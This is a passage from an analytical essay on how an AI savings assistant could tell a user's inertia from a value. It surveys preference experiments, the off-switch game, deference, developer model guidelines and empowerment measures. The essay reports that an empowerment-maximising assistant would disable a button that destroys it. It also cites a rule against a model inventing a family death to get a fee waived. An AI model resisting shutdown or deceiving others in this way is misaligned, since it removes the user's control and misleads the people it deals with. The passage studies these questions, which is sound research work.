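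The display seems to explain little of what remains. Herweg and colleagues showed the lotteries to another 112 people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plain format, which didn't show which outcomes coincided. Nobody broke dominance, because the better lottery was now easy to spot, but between 71% and 87% of clear violations of the other three rules were still intentional. The other possible explanations are the missing opposites, the new label, the joint revisions, the different explanations of the rules and the different participants. Herweg and colleagues changed these together, so we can't tell from their data how much each contributed. Attitudes already differed before people saw any lottery, though, with 82% selecting branch independence in Ohio and 40% in Bonn.

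The word "intentional" may also be too strong. In about 71% of the cases that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the person had declined the rule at the start and never adopted it later. Someone could be placed in this group by leaving every answer unchanged. Nielsen and Rehbeck had warned that declining a rule is hard to interpret, because a person who agrees with it may expect to follow it unaided and prefer to make the choices themselves. An assistant that used this classification could conclude that the worker endorses her inertia in saving when she had only left her answers unchanged.

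### Which violations people correct

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reproduced the published numbers from the Ohio data exactly, then reanalysed the data to account for many observations coming from the same people. For each rule, they tested whether people who had broken it revised their choices to follow it more often than people who had selected and broken the opposite rule revised theirs to follow that one. If not, some of the corrections might reflect a general willingness to obey whatever rule is on the screen. Only the rules on irrelevant alternatives and transitivity passed this test.

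This doesn't mean the other four rules failed. So few people selected the opposite of the consistency rule that there was almost nothing to compare it with, and people corrected 79% of their conflicts with the rule itself. There is better evidence on independence, from an online version that Nielsen and Rehbeck had run with 500 people and only this rule. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, the same rate at which they changed them to fit its opposite.

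Bayle and colleagues then collected new data from 451 people online, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Those who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports the claim that people see such violations as mistakes, though the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. The endorsements look less reliable, because 78% of participants selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% endorsed both.

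Instead of offering participants rules, other researchers give people who broke independence an argument for following it, and people who followed it an argument for breaking it. As Bayle and colleagues note, violations of independence persisted despite such arguments in a small study from 1974 and again in larger recent ones. When researchers put the arguments to 147 people with real money at stake, 32 switched to following independence and 33 switched to breaking it. Researchers who presented only the argument for independence could have reported that reflection leads people to accept it.

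### Retirement choices, asked twice

The experiment by Benjamin and colleagues comes closest to the worker's situation. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments, where each outcome was an amount to spend every year from age 65. Students saw the same investments framed in several ways. For example, one screen might show a risky plan as a sequence of chances, and another only the final amounts and their overall odds.

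The researchers then showed each student two of their answers side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change either answer, both or neither. About half of the pairs were already consistent. Including these pairs made the exercise look less like a list of errors and showed how often people change an answer just because they are invited to.

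Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the exercise. Across both sessions, they made conflicting answers consistent 46% of the time. They made consistent answers conflict only 1.9% of the time, so the invitation to reconsider had little effect by itself. Conflicts fell from 22.4% of those possible in the students' first answers to 8.4% in their last. One kind of conflict didn't decline, starting at 13.9% and ending at 14.2%. It arose when students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment depending on whether they had passed up a sure amount earlier in the same plan. Benjamin and colleagues think this may be a real preference for some people.

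Benjamin and colleagues also asked students why they had changed their answers. In 46% of cases the reason was that the original choice had been a mistake, and in 38% it was "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." The researchers count both reasons as support for the rule, on the grounds that deliberation had helped the students understand their preferences. But taken literally, the second reason means that the questions changed what the students wanted, not that they helped the students discover what they had wanted all along.

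### Measuring an attitude or making one

These results may mean that people have settled attitudes that the experiments measure badly, or that they have no settled attitude until someone asks, in which case the way the question is asked partly determines the answer.

There is good evidence that the measurements were poor. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. That difference could be chance, but when the researchers charged people a dollar to choose for themselves, which led to more revisions per person, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which looks like fatigue. Online participants who understood the instructions less well were more likely to select the opposite of independence. Bayle and colleagues add that people may fail to notice violations of complicated rules even when someone points them out.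 In the Ohio experiment, people left more conflicts unresolved with dominance, independence and branch independence, which all involved mixtures of lotteries, than with the simpler rules.

Repeating the questions gives weaker support than one might expect. Benjamin and colleagues compared each student's choices across the two sessions and found that 68.1% matched before students reconsidered and 72.2% matched afterwards. Random revisions wouldn't have improved the match, but a procedure that pushed everyone in the same direction both times would also have improved it, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that the revised choices better reflect what students value.

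A better test would put the same people through procedures that lean towards opposite verdicts. If people have settled attitudes, each person should move towards the same verdict under both procedures as the questions become clearer, but if the procedure creates the verdict, each person's verdict should change with the direction of the lean. None of these experiments did this. The experiments with arguments come nearest, but in the one with 147 participants each person heard only the case against their own choices, so it can't show how many would have followed whichever argument they heard.

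The evidence suggests that people really do endorse the rule about irrelevant alternatives, although the measurements are very noisy. In the laboratory and again in a new sample, people changed their choices to fit the rule more often than to fit its opposite. Transitivity is disputed, because the Ohio data suggest that violations are mistakes and the Bonn data suggest that they are intentional. For independence, the procedure probably helps shape the answer, since people online changed their choices to fit the rule and its opposite equally often, and arguments moved people in both directions. Some of these changes could still be due to confusion.

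This suggests a working rule, though it doesn't prove that attitudes to independence, let alone inertia, are indeterminate. The assistant should treat an endorsement as evidence of what the worker already valued only to the extent that it stays the same when the questioning changes in ways that shouldn't matter. An endorsement that does change may still count for something. If she makes up her mind while answering, the assistant may have reason to respect her decision from that day on, but it can't use the decision to reinterpret the last six years.

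### Refusals, relapses and biased verdicts

Many people decline to resolve a conflict, and their reasons vary. When students in a study by Benjamin and colleagues kept two conflicting answers, 57% of their explanations were that the situations really differed, and 25% were that some of the options were equally good. The researchers also invited students to rank options when their choices had formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Students declined 160 times out of 591. Only 15% of their explanations for declining were that the options were equally good, while 46% were that they didn't know which they preferred and 14% were that ranking was too hard.

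An assistant should respond differently to each of these reasons. If the worker is indifferent between two rates, the assistant can use either. If she thinks that two situations differ, she may be rejecting an assumption in the assistant's question. If she doesn't know, asking again in the same sitting is more likely to make her come up with an answer than to reveal one she already had. Nielsen and Rehbeck also mention that people can accept a rule in general and make an exception to it without giving up either. The worker might approve of leaving her finances alone and still want this one rate raised, which a form that offered only "value" and "bias" couldn't record.

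Verdicts also fade. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study began with a median of six conflicts and ended the first session with two, but the number had partly risen again by the start of the next session a few weeks later. Circular choices rebounded more sharply. They fell from an average of 1.1 per student to 0.1, then returned to 0.8 before falling to 0.2. If the assistant asks for a verdict straight after showing the worker her forecasts, her answer may therefore reflect a mood that the forecasts produced.

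It isn't obvious that the assistant should act on her later answer. She may have forgotten something important, or a vivid chart may no longer be swaying her. If her answers settle, the assistant can use the one she settles on. If they keep alternating, like those of the philosopher who uses heroin, taking the latest answer would make the choice depend only on when the assistant asked.

A drive can also influence whether the person endorses it. Someone who tends to leave things as they are, for example, will tend to leave a preselected answer unchanged. In the Ohio laboratory, participants' earlier decisions stood unless they changed them. In the online version, Nielsen and Rehbeck required participants to say whether they wanted to keep the rule and whether they wanted to keep their choices. Participants left 47% of conflicts with independence unchanged in the laboratory and 40% online,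 and the overall pattern of responses didn't differ significantly. Requiring an answer stops the assistant from mistaking silence for approval, though it may not remove inertia.

Deference has the opposite effect. A worker who trusts the assistant more than herself may disown her inertia simply because the assistant has drawn attention to it. Among online participants, those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. People who changed their choices to fit the rule took 28 seconds to respond, compared with 41 for those who dropped it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that speed can indicate a strong preference, but that people who switch quickly may also be the least confident in their own choices.

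### How the assistant should ask

After correcting any false beliefs the worker has about her account, the assistant should describe her habit without calling it a virtue or a fault. "You have kept the rate your employer set" is neutral. "You haven't got round to choosing a rate" implies that her habit is a bias, and "You have stuck to your plan" implies that it is a value. The assistant should give equal prominence to the effects on both sides, here the larger pension and the smaller monthly income.

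Next, the assistant should show her the habit alongside whatever it appears to conflict with, and let her revise either or both. If she once said that she wanted a decent income at seventy, she should be able to raise the rate, qualify the statement, do both or do neither. An assistant that lets her change only the rate has already assumed that the rate was the mistake. The options might be that she wants to keep leaving the rate alone, would rather not be someone who does, thinks it depends, or has no settled view. The assistant should not preselect an answer, and it should vary the order of the options. Asking for her reason would then distinguish indifference from confusion, and a correction from a change of mind.

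The assistant should also ask about one or two habits that conflict with nothing she has said. If she disowns those as well, she is probably reacting to the questioning. It should be short, because tired people leave conflicts unresolved and because, as Armstrong warns, long questioning can create preferences that weren't there before. That risk is also why the assistant must have nothing to gain from any particular answer.

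After a few weeks, the assistant should ask again with the order reversed and the wording changed, without reminding her of her earlier answer. Benjamin and colleagues waited two to four weeks, long enough for some corrections to wear off, though no experiment here shows that this is the best interval. If the two verdicts agree and her reasons fit them, the assistant can record the habit as endorsed or disowned, with the date, wording and setting. It shouldn't apply her verdict on leaving a pension alone to an energy tariff.

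If her verdicts differ, or if she says both times that she has no settled view, the assistant should record "unresolved" and stop asking until something relevant changes, such as her income or retirement plans. If she doesn't reply, it should record that instead. Neither entry counts as endorsing the present rate, even if the rate stays the same for now.

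## Deferring to the person

Suppose the savings assistant has asked the worker about her habit twice and recorded "unresolved", and she then asks it to leave her contribution at 5%. A deferring assistant does so whatever her motive, whether she likes having her finances settled or finds any change a chore. It can still correct her if she thinks a higher rate carries a fee, and it can tell her that it would have chosen 8%.

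The usual argument for deferring to the person is that she probably knows better than the assistant what is good for her. Researchers have formalized this argument mathematically, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can immediately take an action whose value to her is U, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. She knows U well enough to act on it, but can't write it down for the robot.

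A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. Its gain over the better of its other two choices is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

The first term is the expected benefit from her allowing the action, which is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching off. The second is the expected harm that her veto prevents, which is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. So it should wait even when it is almost sure the action is good. The same reasoning shows why free information never hurts a decision-maker who can use it properly.

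All of this depends on her choice being informative about U. If the robot treats her veto as unrelated to U, waiting is never better than following its own best guess.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To see how errors affect the gain from waiting, they model a person who errs more often when less is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

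Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her permission closely follows the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. As her errors increase, her permission depends less on U, and the gain shrinks. Unless the robot's best guess is exactly zero, there comes a point at which it does better by following that guess.

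Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that trying to preserve the gain by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Working out what deference is worth

Suppose that raising the worker's rate is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the assistant raises it at once, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it defers, and she judges correctly with probability q, she allows a good change with probability 0.7q and a bad one with probability 0.3(1 − q). The expected value of deferring is therefore 7q − 3(1 − q) = 10q − 3.

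Suppose her judgement is perfect on the value reading (q = 1) and no better than a coin toss on the bias reading (q = 0.5).

| What the assistant does | Value reading | Bias reading |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the rate at once | 4 | 4 |
| Defers to her | 7 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should defer if the person's inertia is a value and act if it is a bias. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, deferring is better than acting only if she is right more often than the assistant. The assistant has a 0.7 probability of being right to raise the rate, so the two policies are equally good when q, the probability that she is right, is also 0.7. Before the assistant can use this argument, it has to know how far to trust her judgement, which depends on whether her inertia is a value or a bias.

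A single q also leaves out the effect of inertia, which pushes her answers in one direction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the person's error rate to differ between good actions and bad ones. If she is right with probability q₊ when the change is good and q₋ when it is bad, deferring is worth 7q₊ − 3(1 − q₋). If her inertia is total, she never approves or objects. When the assistant needs her approval to make the change, deferring is then worth 0, the same as doing nothing. When it makes the change unless she objects, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once. Deferring to her in this case leaves the decision to whoever designed the question.

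### When no fact determines whether she is right

In this argument, q is the probability that she picks the option better for her. If nothing determines which option is better, there is no such probability to estimate. The 0.7 has the same problem, because whether a higher rate is good for her depends partly on how much it matters that she would rather be left alone. The example holds the 0.7 fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

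Watching her answers won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too. Wängberg and colleagues prove that someone who sometimes picks the worse of two options behaves exactly like a rational person whose utility function is sometimes reversed.

Some of the argument still holds. The worker may know that she is about to change jobs or that she has an expensive debt, and these facts matter whether her drive is a value or a bias. The assistant can learn them by asking her, which is a reason to ask before acting. But once it knows about the debt, it could in principle use that information and ignore her request.

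The two readings also imply different values of q, even if no fact favours either one. If q were 0.8 on the bias reading instead of 0.5, deferring would be worth 5 on that reading and 7 on the value reading. That is better than acting at once on either reading, so the unanimity rule would favour deferring. With q at 0.5, the rule excludes doing nothing but doesn't settle whether to act or defer. The case for deferring without deciding between the readings is therefore strongest when the suspected bias is mild or the assistant's own forecast is weak. If the assistant were only 55% confident that a higher rate was better, the person would need to be right only slightly more than 55% of the time on each reading for deferring to be better than acting.

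One could also take a weighted average of the readings. Deferring is then the better choice if the value reading gets a weight above 0.4. But if the drive is indeterminate, somebody has to choose that weight, and nothing learned about the worker would show that the choice was correct.

### Options that the person cannot compare

The original game assumes that the person has a single utility function, which can rank any two options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this assumption. In its version, the person first sends the robot a message listing choices she has made. The robot uses them to estimate her tastes, then decides whether to replace the status quo with a new option, do nothing or defer to her.

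With one utility function, Benavoli and colleagues' results match the earlier ones. A robot that is certain what she wants never does best by deferring to someone who makes mistakes, while an uncertain robot sometimes does. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. When it kept only its best estimate of her tastes, it never deferred. They conclude that designers shouldn't use a model that leaves out its own uncertainty. They add that if consulting her has a downside, a robot that is certain of her tastes won't defer to her even if she is perfectly rational.

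They then consider someone who can't tell two options apart because the difference is too small for her to notice. Deferring to her no longer has a single value, because she might end up with either option. On a cautious criterion, the robot should defer only if the lower of the two expected values is at least as high as what it could get by acting or doing nothing. On a permissive criterion, only the higher value has to reach that level. The designer has to choose between these criteria, and the choice can determine whether the robot defers.

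Benavoli and colleagues also consider a case closer to an indeterminate drive, in which the person has several conflicting utility functions. The worker, for example, might have one that ranks options by how little they disturb her and another that ranks them by the pension they produce. The robot can then reject a policy only if another is better according to the whole set of functions. They prove that if the person chooses rationally and the robot is uncertain, no other policy is better than deferring in this sense. This is weaker than the original theorem, in which waiting was the best choice, because the robot may have no grounds for rejecting immediate action either. If the person also makes mistakes, the result depends on the details of the case.

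Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose differently each time. If the worker has to pick 5% or 8% on a form, she might pick 5% on Monday and 8% on Thursday without making a mistake on either day. A system that assumes she always has a preference will treat the reversal as an error, lower its estimate of q and become less willing to defer to her, when in fact she had no settled preference.

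The same thing can happen when developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, because those people usually have to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable, and using models that can represent that judgment.

### Authority over one's own life

Deference can also be defended without q. The money and the old age it will pay for are the worker's, so the decision is hers, whether or not she makes it well. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may coerce an adult in order to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good.

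This defence works whether her inertia is a value, a bias, or there is no fact about which it is. If it is a value, the assistant is respecting what she wants. Otherwise, the assistant is respecting her right to make her own choice, even if it may be a poor one. The defence needs a moral premise about who should decide, but one can accept that premise without having a view about what her inertia is.

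A critic could reply that people have this authority only because they usually know their own interests best, which was one of Mill's reasons. If so, the defence would depend on q and fail whenever q did. But people seem to keep their authority even when someone else would plainly choose better. Most adults would object if a relative returned their purchases to the shop, and the relative's excellent taste wouldn't settle the complaint.

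There is also a political reason to defer to the person. An assistant that overrode people whenever it rated their judgement as poor would give its developer control over every account it managed, since the developer decides how it rates them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want the benefits or control of AI to be concentrated in the hands of a few. That concern applies even if the assistant has good judgement.

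Defenders of authority have to concede that they haven't shown deferring will make the worker better off. If she retires on too little money, they can't say the policy served her interests, only that it was her decision. That may not satisfy someone who thinks an assistant exists to make its user's life go well.

### Other people and impaired capacity

Her authority covers only her own affairs. If she asks the assistant to empty an account she shares with her husband, that authority doesn't settle what happens to his money. The boundary is hard to draw in the pension case too, because a smaller pension may leave her children paying for her care. If every indirect effect on someone else counted as harm, she would have authority over almost nothing. It seems more reasonable to override or delay a request only when it would take something that belongs to another person or would seriously and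 foreseeably harm them.

The toddler in the car shows another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the toddler's limited capacity to reason. They note that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. English law offers a useful model for adults. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, someone lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise choice isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity.

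An assistant could follow this model by checking whether the worker can explain in her own words what 5% and 8% would each give her, without having to judge which she ought to prefer. Her ability to weigh the options is harder to assess, because someone could argue that inertia stops her from giving the pension its proper weight. But if ordinary inertia counted as incapacity, most savers would lose the right to manage their pensions, and the assistant would be treating inertia as a bias without an argument. Evidence of incapacity therefore has to come from something other than the disputed drive, such as confusion that also shows up in unrelated tasks.

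### Which request counts

Suppose the worker confirms 5% when the form already has 5% filled in, but enters 8% when the box is blank. Both are requests from the same capable adult about her own money, so deferring to her doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow. The assistant has more reason to follow the request she makes with both rates in view and nothing filled in, because it did less to produce that request. Likewise, it has little reason to follow a request it talked her into. This doesn't assume that a blank box reveals what she truly wants.

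Requests can also conflict over time. According to Infobae's *Anthropic revela que las conversaciones con la IA pueden "desempoderar" a los usuarios* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined 1.5 million anonymised conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs that it was displacing people's own judgement. In one kind of case, a user ends a relationship at Claude's suggestion without having reached the decision independently. Severe cases occurred in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the topic. Users tended to rate such conversations favourably at the time, but those who had made important decisions based on the advice later saw it as harmful.

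An assistant that looks only at immediate reactions would therefore miss some regrets. But regret doesn't prove that the earlier choice was wrong, since people also regret reasonable choices that turn out badly. Many of these users were also following the chatbot's lead, so their regret may be a reason for the assistant to say less before they decide, rather than to overrule them afterwards.

Appealing to the worker's authority over her own life doesn't settle conflicts between her earlier and later instructions either. If she tells the assistant in January to refuse any request to lower her rate, and in June asks for a lower rate, she is exercising that authority both times. The assistant must either treat the January instruction as one she can withdraw or refuse a competent adult who is telling it what to do with her money.

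### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI companies have had to choose rules for such conflicts. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. It reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

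OpenAI rejects both literal obedience and guessing what people "really" want. A model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that they might regret it, but the choice remains theirs. When it compares job offers, it can use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

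This is close to the defence from authority. The model may use a theory about what the user would endorse after reflection to decide what to mention, but not to overrule the user. The model still has to make a judgement about bias, because it must suspect that anger is distorting the decision before it brings up regret. But a mistaken suspicion does much less harm here, because it leads to an unnecessary comment rather than an unsent email.

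OpenAI is stricter when a model acts on someone's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user authorises a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to make the arrangements. The model must stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user wants an airline to cancel a $150 fee by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family and must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

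OpenAI also has a rule for conflicts between a user's earlier and later instructions. The model should follow the latest one as long as the user clearly means it to override the earlier one. Suppose a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they do. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask, because the earlier instruction was about impulse orders.

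In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this rule as a valid option but thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making an override considerably harder. His objection has some merit, because someone who asks for protection from a craving gets little from a safeguard they can remove with one sentence when the craving returns. On the other hand, the rule is predictable, and it spares the model from deciding which of the two selves is the real one. A possible compromise is to let the user choose a waiting period in advance, so that the earlier self can delay an override but not block it permanently.

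Users direct the model only within limits set by the application's developer, who in turn works within limits set by OpenAI. If the worker's pension provider built the savings assistant, the software could give her less authority over her account than the moral argument suggests. The Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect it, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

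Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes as a detailed account of the personality the company wants Claude to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to attend to what a person immediately wants, the goals behind the request, the unstated standards a good answer should meet, the person's right to decide matters within their own life, and their wellbeing. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the way the user wants. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

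Anthropic relies more on Claude's character and judgement, and OpenAI more on rules, but both would probably give the savings assistant similar advice, which is to tell the worker about the larger pension once, clearly, and then leave her rate at 5% if she still wants that. This advice assumes she has asked for something. If she has ignored every message for six years, there is no request to defer to, and an assistant that treated her silence as a request would be deferring to her employer, who chose the rate.

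## Preserving the person's options

Even without a request from the worker, the assistant can keep her options open until she settles the question herself, so that it doesn't make a decision for her that she couldn't reverse. This policy of preserving options looks well suited to an indeterminate drive, because the assistant only needs to know what she could still do after each step it might take, and doesn't need a view about what she wants.

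### Measuring what a person can still do

AI researchers measure this with empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can influence which future states come about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the present state, A is the person's next few actions, S′ is the state that follows them, and the maximum is over every way she might choose those actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits someone learns about the resulting state by learning what she did. A person who must choose one of four doors, each leading to a different room, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four doors lead to the same room, she has zero bits.

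The maximum is hard to compute in realistic settings, so recent work often uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information for the actions a person tends to take. The worker has plenty of empowerment over her pension because she can set any contribution rate, but her effective empowerment over it is close to zero because she never changes the rate.

Researchers can estimate these quantities by simulation. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, place simulated people on a small grid. For each first move a person could make, their program runs many three-step simulations in which everyone else, and the person after that first move, moves at random. It records where the person ends up. If P(s′ | a) is the share of runs that end at position s′ after first move a, and P(s′) is the average of those shares over all the moves, the estimate is

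E = (1/|A|) Σₐ Σ P(s′ | a) log [P(s′ | a) / P(s′)],

where |A| is the number of possible moves and the inner sum covers the end positions. The estimate is high when different first moves lead to different places.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train coding assistants, which suggest the next piece of a program for a programmer to accept or reject. The method, Empower, cuts a finished program at a random point. It then finds the longest stretch after the cut whose probability, under a language model that hasn't been shown the task, is above a threshold. The assistant learns to write that stretch and stop, so it fills in the routine code and hands over to the programmer where the program could continue in several ways.

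The mutual information between a person's next word and the future can't exceed the entropy of that word, which measures how unpredictable the word is. A person therefore has little effective empowerment while writing predictable text, so the assistant may as well write it for them.

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on another language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems. They then tested the trained models as assistants on 554 other problems, with a larger model playing the programmer. They compared these assistants with the same models without extra training, some with a cap on the length of suggestions, and with models trained to continue for a fixed or random length. The table shows the share of problems solved with the trained assistants and with the best of these alternatives in each case.

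| Assistant | Empower, Gemma as programmer | Best alternative | Empower, Llama 70B as programmer | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every comparison, though in one its two-point lead is within the margin of error. With Llama 70B as the programmer, untrained assistants limited to short suggestions had more suggestions accepted but solved fewer problems, so acceptance alone is a poor measure of usefulness.

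In a double-blind study, 18 people tried a Python problem with an Empower assistant and with an untrained one that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. Empower also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. For this study, Ellis and colleagues loosened the threshold so that, by their formula, the stretches used to train the assistant could have a probability as low as 6%, compared with 80% in the simulations. A designer therefore has to choose how obvious a step must be before the assistant takes it.

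Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to assistants that act for people, by taking an action automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. This would be a mistake for the savings worker. Her most predictable choice is to leave her rate at 5%, so an assistant trained this way would keep it there without raising the matter with her. An action can be predictable because the choice doesn't matter, as with routine code, or because a strong drive produces it every time. The second case includes actions produced by drives that might be values or biases, and low entropy doesn't distinguish it from the first.

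### Options for people who make mistakes

The original measure of empowerment has the opposite problem, because it counts options that a person would never manage to use. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace it with a measure of how well someone could reach a wide range of possible goals, whatever her actual goals are. For each goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she had it, discounted for delay. Her power is log₂ Σ C(g)², where the square gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably.

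On this measure, a menu can be too long. If a person is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option, the formula gives a best menu size of nine. Beyond that, the added chance of a mistake outweighs the benefit of putting more goals within reach.

The measure also gives an assistant a reason to ask for confirmation before an irreversible step. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each exchange reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1%. If the assistant obeys her first order, her capability C is 0.89. With one confirmation it rises to 0.96, and with a second it falls slightly, because she may fail to confirm an order she meant. If each exchange reduced the value by 10% instead, C would be highest when the assistant obeyed at once.

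But an assistant that maximised this measure would not always leave people free. Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually let a person pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, since she could do less without its help. A worker who wanted to delete her savings assistant would be unable to, because deleting it would reduce her other options. Heitzig and Potham also expect the assistant to give a person the means of self-harm only if it thinks she probably won't use them, so it would need a view about which of her drives are dangerous.

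### When a larger menu is worse

The case for preserving options assumes that an extra option does no harm if the person can ignore it. Economists usually assume this too, and value a menu by its best item. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop the assumption. In their model, u(x) is how much a person values option x when she can commit to it in advance, and v(x) is how strongly x tempts her when the time comes. The value of a menu A is

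U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options on the menu. She picks the option with the highest u + v. The difference between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she picks is the cost of self-control.

Suppose a man values staying home at u = 5 and v = 0, and gambling at u = 0 and v = 4. A menu with only "stay home" is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 to him. If gambling is added, he still stays home, because 5 is more than 4, but the menu is worth only 5 − 4 = 1. Removing the option to gamble would therefore make him better off, even though he never takes it.

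This is the bias reading of his urge. On the value reading, the urge is part of what he wants, so each option is worth u + v and a menu is worth as much as its best option. The table compares the two readings for the original urge and a stronger one.

| Strength of urge (v) | What he does with both options | Bias reading: home only | Bias reading: both | Value reading: home only | Value reading: both |
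|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | stays home | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | gambles | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The larger menu is never worse if the drive is a value, but it is worse in both rows if the drive is a bias. An assistant that always preserves options therefore treats the drive as a value, even if its designer meant it to be neutral.

In the first row, the unanimity rule favours removing the option, which helps on one reading and does no harm on the other. But this holds only if it is certain that the man will never prefer to gamble. The economist David Kreps pointed out that people who are unsure of their future tastes have reason to keep their options open. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, notes that Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't represent this motive. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, extends the model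 to someone who expects temptation and is also unsure what is best for him. If there is any chance that the man will, on reflection, want to gamble, the value reading favours keeping the option, and the readings disagree again.

The model also doesn't prove that the bias reading is right, because it measures his welfare by what he would commit to beforehand, which is a normative assumption. Gul and Pesendorfer note that in an older model, where a person's preferences change over time, removing an option never counts as a clear improvement, because the later self loses something it wanted.

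Toussaert tested whether temptations burden people even when they resist them. Participants did a tedious task for money and could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational story. Between 23% and 36% of them preferred to have the story removed, even though they ranked having the choice above being given the story. Nearly all of these people predicted that they would resist, and when some of them got the choice anyway, only one read the story. Participants did worse on the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting took effort. A value learner that observed only whether these people read the story would have concluded that it made no difference to them.

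The worker's inertia is different because other contribution rates don't tempt her, so keeping them available does little harm. If her inertia is a bias, the problem is that she won't use them.

### Asking to lose an option

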